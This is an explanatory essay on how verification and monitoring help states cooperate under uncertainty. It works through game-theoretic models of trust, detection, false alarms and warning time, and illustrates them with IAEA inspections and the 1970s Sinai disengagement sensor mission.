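# Verification and monitoring as a way for states to cooperate under uncertainty: the IAEA and what it suggests for other technologies

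## Why do states fail to cooperate when both would gain?

In international politics, verification means judging from evidence whether a party is keeping a commitment. Monitoring means collecting that evidence, for example by inspecting a plant, filming a storeroom or photographing a missile field from a satellite. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the best-known such system, and its inspectors check that states use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. When governments accept such intrusions, they do so because of a problem much older than nuclear weapons. Two states may both prefer that neither build a certain weapon, and both know this, yet still both build it.

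States can fail to cooperate because no authority above them enforces their promises. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, meaning the absence of a common government rather than disorder. Oye points out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that a state cannot hand over ultimate control of its own conduct, so it cannot guarantee that it will keep its word. The possibility of a broken promise can be enough to block an agreement that would leave everyone better off.

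### Two games and four outcomes

Theorists usually describe the problem with two simple games. The less severe one, the Stag Hunt, comes from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters surround a stag. If all hold their places, they catch it and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he eats lightly, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis applied the parable to arms. He compared holding one's place to disarming, and chasing the rabbit to keeping a high level of arms.

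The harsher game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners are suspects in a major crime, but the authorities can prove only a minor one. If both stay silent, both get a light sentence. If only one informs, he goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both inform, both get a moderate one. Each prisoner does better by informing, whatever the other does. So both inform, and both serve longer than if both had stayed silent.

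Theorists label each game's four outcomes using C for cooperate and D for defect, with a player's own move first. The numbers below are payoffs, and higher is better.

| Outcome | What happens | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | Both cooperate | 4 | 3 |
| DC | I exploit the other | 3 | 4 |
| DD | Both defect | 2 | 2 |
| CD | The other exploits me | 1 | 1 |

Only the top two rows differ, but they change why a player might defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, he wants to exploit the other player and also fears being exploited. In the Stag Hunt, only the fear remains, so a hunter who felt sure of his companions would have no reason to leave. Jervis gives several reasons he might doubt them: another hunter may misunderstand the situation, may be unable to resist a rabbit when he sees one, or may himself distrust a third member of the group. Voicing suspicion makes matters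 worse, because a hunter who does so looks as if he is about to defect.

Rankings like this also appear in real planning documents, such as a 1903 British army memorandum, reprinted by Jervis, about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, wrote that Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it built a line and Russia did not, while Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it built and Britain did not. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money without improving its position, but this was still better than letting Russia build alone. On this reasoning, Britain should build. Nicholson never mentioned the case in which neither side built, and Jervis notes that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

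Some conflicts fit neither game. Oye calls a situation Deadlock when at least one side prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so there is no common gain to miss. If Washington and Moscow both prefer an arms race to arms control, they will race, and inspectors will not help. In the opposite case, Harmony, each side would cooperate whatever the other did, so nobody needs checking. Monitoring can therefore help only in cases between Deadlock and Harmony. Oye repeats a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that analysts who see a conflict should suspect Deadlock first, and only then ask why two states missed a bargain that both wanted.

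### The security dilemma

Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) traces the term to John Herz in 1950 and describes how the problem usually unfolds. One state arms, puts its forces on alert or finds new allies. Other states feel less secure and respond in kind, and hostility grows until neither side is better off than before.

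Jervis illustrates the security dilemma with the Royal Navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid other states' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies. When Germany began building a powerful navy before the First World War, the Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis calls this position half correct. The German navy was a weapon against Britain, but the Germans knew, and the British often overlooked, that British ships could threaten German trade and colonies in every quarrel.

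A government whose rival has built a new fleet therefore has to judge whether the rival is motivated by greed or fear, because the right response depends on the answer. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) gives China and Russia as current examples of states about which Americans must make this judgement. He writes that the standard prescription for a greedy adversary is deterrence. An insecure adversary is harder to deal with, since a military build-up may increase the fear that led it to build the fleet.

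### What monitoring can and cannot reveal

Whether a rival acts from greed or fear is only part of what a government does not know. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) surveys a large literature that explains conflict by rivals' uncertainty about each other's preferences, capabilities, past actions and future intentions. A government considering a treaty must therefore ask what the other side wants, what it can do, what it is doing now and what it may want later.

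Monitoring most directly reduces uncertainty about what the other side is doing now. Inspectors can count missiles, weigh material and see whether a plant is running. They can also learn much about what a state is able to do, because most military capability consists of buildings, stocks and machines, though the skill of a state's engineers is harder to measure.

Inspectors can observe compliance but not intentions, since an aggressor waiting for a better moment complies just as a peaceful state does. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, holds that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions, and concludes that competition will remain the norm. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) challenged him in *Correspondence*. Kydd had earlier used formal models to show how a trustworthy state can set itself apart through gestures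 that would require too great a sacrifice from an untrustworthy one. However, according to *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, an article in *International Security*, a state that wants to prove its peaceful motives must often make itself more vulnerable to potential aggressors.

A treaty partner doesn't have to settle all of this dispute. It needs to know whether the other side is building the weapon, and it can often find that out without knowing the reasons for the other side's restraint. But no inspector can observe what a state will want in ten years. Jervis lists this among the difficulties that are present in international politics but not in the Stag Hunt, because leaders cannot bind their successors, values shift, and new opportunities arise. Monitoring can at best detect a change of mind once it begins to show in factories and laboratories.

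### How much trust is enough

How sure must a state be before it cooperates? Let p be the probability, in its own estimate, that the other side will cooperate. Cooperating brings CC with probability p and CD otherwise. Defecting brings DC with probability p and DD otherwise. Cooperation is therefore the better choice when

p × CC + (1 − p) × CD ≥ p × DC + (1 − p) × DD.

Collecting the terms gives

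p × (CC − DC) ≥ (1 − p) × (DD − CD),

and solving for p in a Stag Hunt gives

p ≥ (DD − CD) / (CC − DC + DD − CD).

Here DD − CD is what a state loses by cooperating with a partner who defects, and CC − DC is what it gains by cooperating with a partner who cooperates. The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain.

With the Stag Hunt payoffs from the table, the threshold is (2 − 1) / (4 − 3 + 2 − 1), or 0.5, so an even chance that the other state will cooperate is enough. Suppose that being exploited means losing a war, so that CD falls from 1 to −7 while the other payoffs stay the same. The threshold rises to 0.9. Both states still prefer mutual cooperation to any other outcome, but a state that is 80 per cent sure of its partner should now defect. A larger gain from mutual cooperation can offset the danger. If CC rises from 4 to 12, the threshold returns to 0.5.

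Trust alone cannot produce cooperation in a single play of the Prisoner's Dilemma. CC − DC is negative, so the inequality fails even when p equals 1. Cooperation has to depend on something else, such as repeated dealings in which each side can detect and respond to the other's cheating. A state that is unsure what the other will do must consider the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. Oye maintains that only the order matters in games played once, but this is right only about which outcomes can be stable when each side correctly foresees the other's move.

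Cooperation can fail even if only one state distrusts the other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky derive the same threshold from a model in which each state may be normal, with Stag Hunt preferences, or bad, always acting aggressively. Suppose everyone knows that state A is normal, but A thinks B is probably bad. A will defect to protect itself. Even a normal B can foresee this and will defect too. In their model, peace requires both states to clear the threshold. Even then, peace is only one of two stable outcomes, because each state will still defect if it expects the other to.

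Doubt about what the other state believes can also prevent cooperation. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, study two states that are slightly unsure whether they are playing a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma, because neither knows exactly how far current weapons favour the attacker. At least one of them has only an approximate reading of the situation, though the error can be arbitrarily small. A state whose reading points clearly to a Prisoner's Dilemma defects. A state with a slightly more favourable reading also defects, because it thinks it likely enough that the other's reading is less favourable than its own. The same reasoning then applies to each slightly more favourable reading, until no reading, however favourable, supports cooperation. In their leading example, this happens when the trust threshold is above one half. Letting the two governments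 talk first often does not change the result.

This is an extreme result, and governments do sometimes cooperate. It depends on each side never being quite sure what the other believes, however good its own information. In related work on repeated dealings, Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that two normal states eventually learn to trust each other if both see the same signals, but can remain in conflict permanently if only one side sees each signal. This suggests that a monitoring finding known to both governments may be worth more than equally good intelligence that one of them keeps to itself.

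### Vulnerability, waiting and inspection

The jump from 0.5 to 0.9 came entirely from the harm of being exploited, which Jervis thinks drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today is likely to take the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. States are usually less vulnerable. Jervis quotes Adam Smith's reply to a friend who feared that war would ruin England: "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation."

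Jervis argues that a state that can survive being exploited does not have to choose at the same moment as its rival, without knowing what the rival will do. It can wait for the rival to act and then respond, because the first loss will not be fatal. He compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait until a state showed itself to be an aggressor and then stop it. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would already be in grave danger by that point. Austria therefore claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' internal affairs, and Britain rejected the doctrine.

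The arithmetic supports him, within limits. Suppose that one state moves first and the other sees the move correctly and, if it is normal, answers in kind. The first mover can no longer get DC, because the other state will answer defection with defection, leaving both with 2. With the original payoffs, the first mover should cooperate if p × 4 + (1 − p) × 1 is at least 2, which requires a p of at least one third instead of one half. With CD at −7, the requirement falls from 0.9 to about 0.82. Acemoglu and Wolitzky add the chance that the second state mistakes a peaceful move for a hostile one. Their condition implies that taking turns stops helping once such mistakes happen more than one time in three with the original payoffs, or one time in eleven with CD at −7. The states with the most to lose can tolerate the fewest errors, so the quality of the evidence matters as much as the chance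 to wait for it.

Safety does not help states cooperate when one state gains it by growing stronger than everyone else, because that state can then exploit the others from a secure position, and they will arm. Jervis's best case for cooperation is a state that would not suffer greatly if others cheated on an arms control agreement but would lose a lot in the long run if the agreement collapsed. The same reasoning led some American analysts around 1960 to conclude that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better.

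Jervis discusses inspection only briefly, late in his argument. He writes that it can ease the security dilemma if each side is ready to cooperate when it expects the other to, as in the Stag Hunt. He concedes that even a perfect inspection system could not guarantee that the other side will never develop aggressive aims and the arms to pursue them. But by "relieving immediate worries and providing warning of coming dangers", inspection can meet a significant part of a state's need to protect itself against future threats, and so make cooperation more feasible now. Breaking one large bargain into many small ones also helps, because each side can check the other's conduct at every step and loses little if the other cheats. Jervis cites no inspected agreement to support his claim about inspection, but the IAEA's work since then provides nearly half a century of cases.

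## How does monitoring make cheating unprofitable?

In a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, a state would defect even if it knew its rival's move in advance, so inspection cannot make cooperation the better choice. Monitoring matters when the game is repeated, because a state can then respond to what it has seen, and a rival that expects the response may decide not to cheat.

Ikle (1960), discussing future treaties with the Soviet Union in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, also argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state from cheating unless the state fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He discussed four possibilities: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the position that country would have held without the agreement, and measures that go further.

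### When cheating stops paying

Suppose that two states play a Prisoner's Dilemma every year. A state gets 5 for exploiting the other (DC), 3 for mutual cooperation (CC), 1 for mutual defection (DD) and 0 for being exploited (CD). Each values a payoff next year at δ times the same payoff today, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. A δ of 0.9 describes a patient government, and 0.5 one that thinks mostly about the present. One of the two states can cheat in secret, and in each year that it cheats, monitoring detects the violation with probability q. After a detection, both states defect every year from the next year on.

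Complying for ever is worth CC / (1 − δ), which is 30 when δ is 0.9. Mutual defection for ever is worth DD / (1 − δ), or 10. A year of cheating brings an immediate gain of DC − CC and a chance q of losing the difference between those two futures, starting a year later. Cheating therefore does not pay if

δ × q × (CC − DD) / (1 − δ) ≥ DC − CC,

and solving for q gives

q ≥ (1 − δ)(DC − CC) / (δ(CC − DD)).

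At δ = 0.9 the threshold is 0.11, so monitoring that misses a violation in eight years out of nine is just enough to deter cheating. Cheating year after year does not help. At that threshold, a persistent cheater would collect 5 a year for nine years on average before exposure, and the whole stream, discounted, is again worth exactly 30. At δ = 0.5 the threshold is 1, so detection must be certain. No amount of monitoring will deter a government that is any less patient than that.

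In this example, the injured state responds only by returning to the situation without a treaty. If it instead held the cheater to 0 a year rather than 1, the threshold would fall to 0.07 for the patient government and to two thirds for the impatient one. A harsher response can make up for weaker monitoring if the cheater believes it will happen. During the Cold War, it was often doubtful that such threats would be believed. Acemoglu and Wolitzky recall a remark by the strategist Thomas Schelling, who had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France, though nobody doubted that they would defend California.

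Detection may also be certain but slow. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, studies states that first bargain over the terms of a deal and then have to enforce it, with a lag during which the cheater meets no response. If the lag were zero, nobody would gain by cheating. Otherwise, with r as the yearly discount rate and Δ as the lag in years, his condition for an enforceable deal is

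r × Δ ≤ ln((DC − DD) / (DC − CC)).

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is about 0.69. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, cheating would be unprofitable even if discovery took nearly seven years. This assumes that the cheater gains the same modest amount each year, but a weapons programme may bring nothing for years and then a decisive advantage.

Fearon concludes that governments have no reason to negotiate seriously over a deal they expect to be unable to monitor or enforce. Negotiations therefore mostly concern things that states can check, where haggling over terms may look like the main obstacle. In his model, patience makes a deal easier to enforce, but it also gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms, since it will live with them for a long time.

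### False alarms

The calculation above assumed that every alarm was true. A false alarm is a signal of cheating when no cheating has occurred, and inspectors who work with samples, sensors and satellite images cannot rule it out. Suppose that a state which complies faces a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, and that any alarm ends cooperation for good. The agreement will then last 20 years on average even if nobody ever breaks it. The value of complying, V, satisfies

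V = 3 + 0.9 × (0.95 × V + 0.05 × 10),

which gives about 23.8 instead of 30. A faithful state has lost a fifth of what the treaty was worth.

False alarms also weaken deterrence. A cheater has less to lose, and because complying also carries some risk of punishment, only the added risk from cheating deters it. The required detection probability rises from 0.11 to about 0.21. With these payoffs, each extra percentage point of false alarms raises the required detection probability by two points. The government with a δ of 0.5 could already be deterred only if detection was certain, so even a tiny rate of false alarms makes the agreement unworkable for it.

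The two states can limit the damage by suspending cooperation for a fixed time and then resuming it. In the table, δ stays at 0.9 and the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent.

| Length of suspension | Detection probability needed | Value of complying |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.51 | 27.8 |
| 5 years | 0.37 | 26.9 |
| 10 years | 0.27 | 25.5 |
| Permanent | 0.21 | 23.8 |

A short suspension sacrifices less of the treaty's benefit when the alarm is false, but it deters cheating less, so it needs better monitoring. If inspectors can detect half of all violations each year, a four-year suspension is enough to deter cheating, and complying is worth 27.3. Ending the treaty permanently would then only make false alarms more damaging. A one-year suspension would fail here even if detection were certain, because the cheater would gain 2 immediately and lose 2 a year later, when the loss counts slightly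 less.

Official assessments have sometimes ignored false alarms. In 1979 the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, said the intelligence agencies graded verification by the chance of detecting a violation. A chance above 90 per cent was graded "high confidence", and one below 10 per cent "very low". O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, objects that a government could get a perfect score by declaring a violation on any evidence, however weak. It would never miss a cheater, but the treaty would collapse. Assessing a verification system therefore requires at least two numbers: the chance of an accusation if the other side is guilty and the chance if it is innocent. Governments can trade one against the other by changing how much evidence they require before making an accusation.

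If deterrence works perfectly, nobody cheats and every alarm is false. The watching state must respond anyway, because otherwise cheating would become worthwhile again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky discuss this problem in a repeated game in which one state makes a claim, for instance by occupying territory or acquiring arms, and the other sees only roughly how large the claim is. Schelling had recommended a tripwire, a threshold that always brings a response when crossed. In their account, a tripwire can keep the risk of conflict very low if extreme readings are strong evidence of a large claim, both sides see the readings, and both care enough about the future. If only the responder sees a reading, it will be tempted to dismiss an alarming one as bad luck, and its rival will never know that the threshold was crossed. Once the rival expects this, the tripwire no longer deters it.

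### Why inspectors visit at random

The probability of detection also depends on where and when inspectors look, because a state that can predict a visit can plan its cheating to avoid it. Mathematicians study this contest as an inspection game. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines this as a model in which an inspector checks whether another party is keeping a legal obligation, such as an arms control treaty, that it may have an interest in violating. The field began with disarmament problems in the 1960s and later spread to auditing and the enforcement of pollution rules (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*).

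*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes and extends a classic version devised by the mathematician Melvin Dresher. The inspector has fewer visits than there are periods, and the inspected state can count the visits as they happen. In the smallest case, there are two periods and one visit, and the state can violate at most once. The state gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 from a detected one. If the inspector always visited in the same period, the state would violate in the other.

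The inspector's best plan is to visit in the first period with a probability of one third. A state that violates at once then has one chance in three of losing 1 and two in three of gaining 1, so it expects a gain of one third. If it waits, there is one chance in three that the inspector will have used up the visit and the state can violate safely. It again expects a gain of one third, so neither choice is better for the state. The state has to be unpredictable too, and in equilibrium it violates in the first period with a probability of one third. Over both periods, it attempts a violation in five cases out of nine, and the inspector catches it in only one of those five.

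The state's expected gain falls quickly as the inspector makes more visits. With twelve monthly periods and the same stakes, von Stengel's formula gives a gain of 0.85 with one visit, 0.55 with three and 0.18 with six. The gain reaches zero only when the inspector can visit every month. An inspectorate that watches many states must also divide its visits among them. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) treats this problem as a game among all the states under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

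Von Stengel adds a result that suits nuclear material, which a state might divert a little at a time until it had enough for a bomb. If the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward, the inspector's best schedule is the same however many violations the state plans or has already committed undetected, so the inspector can follow it without knowing either number.

The inspector can do better by announcing the odds of a visit and committing to dates drawn at random. According to von Stengel, the state then complies as long as any visits remain. In the two-period case, it violates only if the inspector has already come in the first period, which happens one time in three. The inspector gains from this if it considers even a detected violation a failure, as treaty partners usually do.

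### Why some cheating can persist

The state in Dresher's model cheats because visits run out. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe another reason to cheat, which applies even under constant monitoring. In their game, one state chooses whether to violate, and a second chooses whether to retaliate based on imperfect evidence. The second state wants to retaliate only if there was a violation. If the first state never violated, the second would dismiss every alarm as false, so the first could violate safely. But if the first always violated, the second would always retaliate, and violating would not be worthwhile. In the only equilibrium, the first state sometimes violates, and the second retaliates after some alarms but not all.

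The first state cheats less often when the evidence is better. Suppose the second state considers retaliating against an innocent act and ignoring a violation equally bad, so it retaliates only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. In equilibrium, the first state cheats just under 5 per cent of the time if 5 per cent of innocent acts look like violations, and about 9 per cent of the time if 10 per cent do.

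This rate does not depend on the size of the penalty. With a harsher penalty, the second state can retaliate less often and still deter cheating. The political scientist George Tsebelis used the same logic to argue that higher fines make the police less active and leave the crime rate unchanged. Acemoglu and Wolitzky regard this as an extreme case, since higher fines would reduce crime if police effort responded less sharply to the crime rate. It is still a reason for caution about the earlier calculation, in which a harsher response made up for weaker monitoring, because that result depended on the assumption that the injured state would respond to every violation it found.

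Better monitoring can also leave a government less sure what an alarm means. Officials in the Reagan administration wanted verification that would give unambiguous evidence of Soviet conduct, and O'Neill used an example to show why this was the wrong goal. In the example, an indicator reads either "guilty" or "innocent". The old version reads "guilty" for 30 per cent of violations and 20 per cent of innocent cases, and the new version for 76 per cent and 10 per cent. When both governments adjust to the new indicator, the chance of a violation falls from 53 per cent to 12 per cent. Yet the chance that a "guilty" reading reflects a violation also falls, from 63 per cent to 50 per cent.

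In a thousand cases under the new indicator, about 116 states violate, and 88 of them produce a "guilty" reading. About 88 of the 884 that comply also produce one, so a guilty reading is about as likely to come from a compliant state as from a violator. The evidence is this ambiguous because cheating has become rare, and the inspecting government is better off overall.

O'Neill invented his numbers to prove that an outcome is possible, not to forecast it. In another of his examples, a better indicator increases cheating from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent. The new indicator is most useful to a government that accuses only on strong evidence, so the inspecting government becomes more cautious about accusing, and its rival cheats a little more. Both governments still prefer the new indicator.

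*Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman, 1989) finds a related paradox in agreements that no third party enforces, in which states use verification technology less often as it improves. The number of inspections or accusations is therefore a poor measure of how well monitoring works. An inspectorate with little to report may have deterred cheating or failed to detect it.

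### How misread signals start and prolong conflict

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, two states take turns moving first, each unsure whether to trust the other. A state sometimes mistakes a peaceful move for a hostile one, but never the reverse. These false alarms do more damage when the accused state does not know about them, so peaceful states learn to trust each other when signals are shared, but not always when they are private.

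Suppose first that both states see every reading. If B misreads a peaceful move by A and turns hostile, A knows why, does not think worse of B, and keeps making peaceful moves until B reads one correctly. In the model an aggressive state never makes a peaceful move, so one correct reading convinces B that A is not aggressive.

Now suppose that only B sees its reading of A. If B misreads a peaceful move and turns hostile, A cannot tell whether B is aggressive by nature, is responding to something it thinks A did, or has made a peaceful move that A misread. If A's trust falls far enough, A turns hostile too, as B expected. Neither makes another peaceful move, so neither learns anything more about the other, and the conflict never ends.

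In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, conflict can also come and go when states know how relations stand but don't remember how they got that way. The longer two states have dealt with each other, the more chances there have been for an accident to start a conflict, and the less either can infer from a current conflict about the other's character. Eventually one of them risks a peaceful move. Acemoglu and Wolitzky see a similar pattern in Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought a series of civil wars from 1851 until a power-sharing agreement in 1957. They doubt that a softening of either side's aims explains the agreement, because hard-line leaders arranged it.

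In this version, more accurate monitoring reduces conflict only modestly. Suppose each state thinks there is a one in five chance that the other is aggressive, and being exploited would hurt it as much as peace would benefit it. If 5 per cent of peaceful moves look hostile, the states try peace again every 7 periods and are in conflict about 18 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent look hostile, they try again every 30 periods and are still in conflict about 14 per cent of the time. When mistakes are rare, a hostile reading is stronger evidence of bad intentions, so trust takes longer to recover.

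These results assume, unrealistically, that governments calculate perfectly and know how often they misread each other. The contrast between private and shared evidence is probably more reliable than the percentages. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that helping states recognise each other's misperceptions may be among the most important things international organisations do. An inspectorate can help by letting the accused state explain an anomaly before its partners respond, though the access this requires may expose military secrets.

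## When does warning come early enough to make cooperation safe?

An accused state needs time to explain an anomaly, and its partners need time to check the explanation. If the accused state is violating the agreement, it can continue the prohibited work in the meantime. A state that relies on monitoring must therefore consider whether it could still protect itself after this delay if the worst interpretation of the evidence proved correct.

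### The warning margin

The warning margin is the time left between a completed response and the point at which a violation gives an advantage that nobody can undo:

warning margin = time until the advantage is irreversible − time to detect − time to assess and decide − time to respond.

If the result is negative, the state learns about the violation but cannot stop it from taking effect. It has information without protection.

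Suppose that a secret weapons programme would give a state a decisive advantage after 12 months. The other side needs 2 months to assess the evidence and 5 to rebuild the forces it gave up, which leaves 5 months for detection. If inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of finding the programme each month, the probability that they find it in time is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67. If the advantage takes only 9 months, inspectors have 2 months to find the programme, and the probability falls to 0.36. If it takes 7, the other side would need all 7 months to respond, even if inspectors found the programme on the first day.

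Averages can mislead here. With a 20 per cent chance of detection each month, a violation takes five months to detect on average, so the average margin in the first case is exactly zero. Even so, one violation in three would be detected too late.

Timely warning reduces the trust a state needs to cooperate. In the Stag Hunt where being exploited is worth −7, a state warned in time falls back to mutual defection, worth 2. If warning comes in time with probability w, cooperating with a cheater is worth 2w − 7(1 − w) on average. This average replaces the −7 for CD in the trust threshold. The table is based on the assumptions that assessment takes 2 months and that the chance of detection is 20 per cent a month.

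| Months until the advantage | Months to respond | Months left for detection | Chance of timely warning | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 5 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| 12 | 5 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 2 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 18 | 5 | 11 | 0.91 | 0.44 |

With a nine-month programme, cutting the response from five months to two lowers the threshold from 0.85 to 0.75. Better inspection alone would have to raise the monthly chance of detection from 20 to 43 per cent to get the same result. If timely warning were certain, the threshold would be zero. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) likewise argues that sufficient monitoring removes the need for trust.

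These figures are somewhat optimistic because they assume that the state acts on every real warning and that rearming late leaves it no worse off than never having disarmed. If rearming late left it with 1 instead of 2, the threshold in the twelve-month case would be 0.78.

Governments can also use up all the warning time assessing the threat. Five months before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, a State Department memo put the odds of war at better than even, according to JTA's *U.S. knew of Yom Kippur War's possibility early on, uncovered memo shows* (2013). Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that Israel received warnings too, but American intelligence failed to see the threat as imminent. Ray Cline, the State Department's intelligence chief, said the Americans had been partly "brainwashed by the Israelis, who brainwashed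 themselves".

### Two withdrawals in the Sinai

The 1973 war left Israeli troops on the western bank of the Suez Canal, surrounding Egypt's Third Army, which depended on supplies that passed through United Nations checkpoints. *Sensors in the Sinai* (Vannoni, 1998) reports that, as a result, Israel had to keep about 100,000 troops west of the canal, its reservists could not go home, and its economy fell to 70 per cent of capacity. Egypt's Field Marshal El-Gamasy counted 452 incidents between the ceasefire and the first disengagement agreement.

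Henry Kissinger, the American Secretary of State, persuaded President Sadat of Egypt to seek a limited Israeli withdrawal as the first of several steps. A complete settlement would have taken years, while a smaller agreement would produce results soon and let each side see whether the other kept its word before risking more.

Egypt and Israel signed the first agreement, Sinai I, on 18 January 1974. Israel withdrew to high ground about 20 km east of the canal, and UN troops occupied a buffer zone 6 to 10 km wide. Each army could keep no more than 7,000 troops, 30 tanks and 72 artillery pieces in a strip of similar width on its side of the buffer. As the Israelis left each area, the UN force held it for a few hours and then handed it to the Egyptians.

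Egypt and Israel relied on UN patrols, their own reconnaissance and occasional high-altitude American flights to monitor Sinai I, with no ground sensors. Vannoni reports that both sides kept the agreement scrupulously. Israel had returned less than a tenth of the Sinai and still held the mountain passes, so an Egyptian violation would have done it limited harm.

The next step was harder to keep small. The Giddi and Mitla passes, about 30 km from the canal, were the main routes across the Sinai for large mechanised forces, whose supply trucks need roads and firm ground. Egypt wanted Israel out of both. Israel also wanted to keep its electronic listening station at the western end of the Giddi Pass. In March 1975 the Israeli defence minister, Shimon Peres, said Israel needed twelve hours of warning but would have only six under the agreement then on offer. If Israel needed all twelve hours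 to respond, the warning would have been six hours too short.

The talks were also stuck on Israel's demand that Egypt formally renounce belligerency, which Sadat felt unable to do. On 18 March Scowcroft (1975), a White House official, passed President Ford a warning from Kissinger that the talks could fail within 48 hours. They did fail, but resumed that summer through American mediation. Sadat said he might accept Americans at the Giddi station, and Peres pressed for American civilians to run warning posts in the buffer zone.

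Under Sinai II, signed on 4 September 1975, Israel left the passes but kept its listening station. Egypt got its own station facing the Israeli lines, and the United States paid $13 million for it. The new buffer zone covered four times the area of the old one. In the limited-force zones, each side could have up to 8,000 troops, 75 tanks and 72 short-range artillery pieces, and neither could place weapons within range of the other's lines.

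### What each side could see

Each government watched the other's forces from its own listening station and flew reconnaissance missions as far as the middle of the buffer zone. Neither shared these findings. About 4,200 UN troops patrolled the buffer and inspected garrisons in the limited-force zones, while American aircraft surveyed the whole area every seven to ten days.

The Sinai Field Mission, a civilian American operation, watched the passes. Congress had barred serving military and intelligence personnel from operating the system, so State Department officers ran it with staff from a contractor, E-Systems. The mission began work on 22 February 1976 with four fields of sensors at the entrances to the passes. It also supervised the two listening stations, and its first inspection found several forbidden weapons at the Israeli one. Israel removed them before inspectors returned three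 days later.

Typically, a buried seismic sensor first detected a vehicle's vibrations, from as far as 500 metres away. The sensors lay in strings of three at right angles to the road. Heavier vehicles also set off the more distant sensors, so operators could estimate a vehicle's size. Observers in a watch station then looked for the vehicle through telescopes and night-vision devices, which showed large vehicles up to 20 km away by day and 5 km at night. One entrance to the Giddi Pass had no watch station, so a patrol had to investigate each intrusion there until a camera arrived in 1977.

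If the observers judged a movement illegal, the duty officer sent the same unencrypted message to Israel, Egypt and the UN. The message could arrive within five minutes. Because both governments received the same report at the same time, neither had to guess what the other knew. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, peaceful states learn to trust each other under exactly this condition.

The sensors went off about 200 times a day, or nearly 290,000 times in four years. Some 6,000 permitted vehicles passed through each month, camels and gazelles walked over the sensor fields, and rodents chewed electrical connectors. The mission reported only 90 violations: 67 by Israel, 2 by Egypt, 19 by unidentified aircraft and 2 by unidentified people. All were fairly minor, and a joint commission under a UN chairman resolved them.

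Pregenzer, Vannoni and Biringer, in *Cooperative Monitoring of Regional Security Agreements*, argue that every shared monitoring system needs agreed procedures for false alarms. They add that governments usually keep the right to reach their own conclusions, using their own intelligence as well as the shared monitoring data.

No army tried to force the passes while the mission was there, so nobody measured how many hours of warning these arrangements gave. The sensors reduced detection and reporting to minutes, but they could not slow an armoured column. Most of the warning time must have come from distance and the limits on forces. To mount a large attack, Egypt would first have had to bring many more tanks across the canal, in view of UN inspectors and the Israeli listening station, and then cross the buffer zone. American flights might have detected a build-up that took weeks, but probably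 not a march that took hours.

The mission at the passes gave the last warning. Israel wanted that warning sooner and asked the Americans to move the western sensors further towards Egypt. They refused because Sinai II allowed them to watch only the approaches to the passes.

### What else kept the peace

In March 1975 Israel refused to leave the passes, but by September it had agreed to. The warning stations help explain the change, but so do other parts of the bargain. Israel was giving up oil fields that supplied about half its oil, and the United States gave it assurances about oil, military aid and consultation if Soviet forces intervened. Sadat had broken with Moscow and could not easily fight without Soviet arms. He hoped to recover his territory with American support and concentrate on Egypt's economy.

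Vannoni says the confidence that monitoring created was a major contributor to the peace treaty of March 1979. That is hard to test because the Sinai offers no comparison case without sensors, and Vannoni worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which promotes this kind of monitoring. Both governments had strong reasons to avoid another war and might have done so with fewer instruments. Israel seems less likely to have given up the passes without some substitute for the warning it had there.

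The Americans shut down the sensors at the passes in January 1980, as Israel withdrew further east under the treaty. The treaty limited forces and equipment in four zones, three in the Sinai and one along the Israeli side of the border. According to the Washington Institute, the UN Security Council failed to provide a peacekeeping force, so Egypt and Israel agreed on a separate Multinational Force and Observers (MFO), which started work on 25 April 1982. The MFO observes, verifies and reports possible violations, and more than a dozen countries supply its troops, according to the US National Guard.

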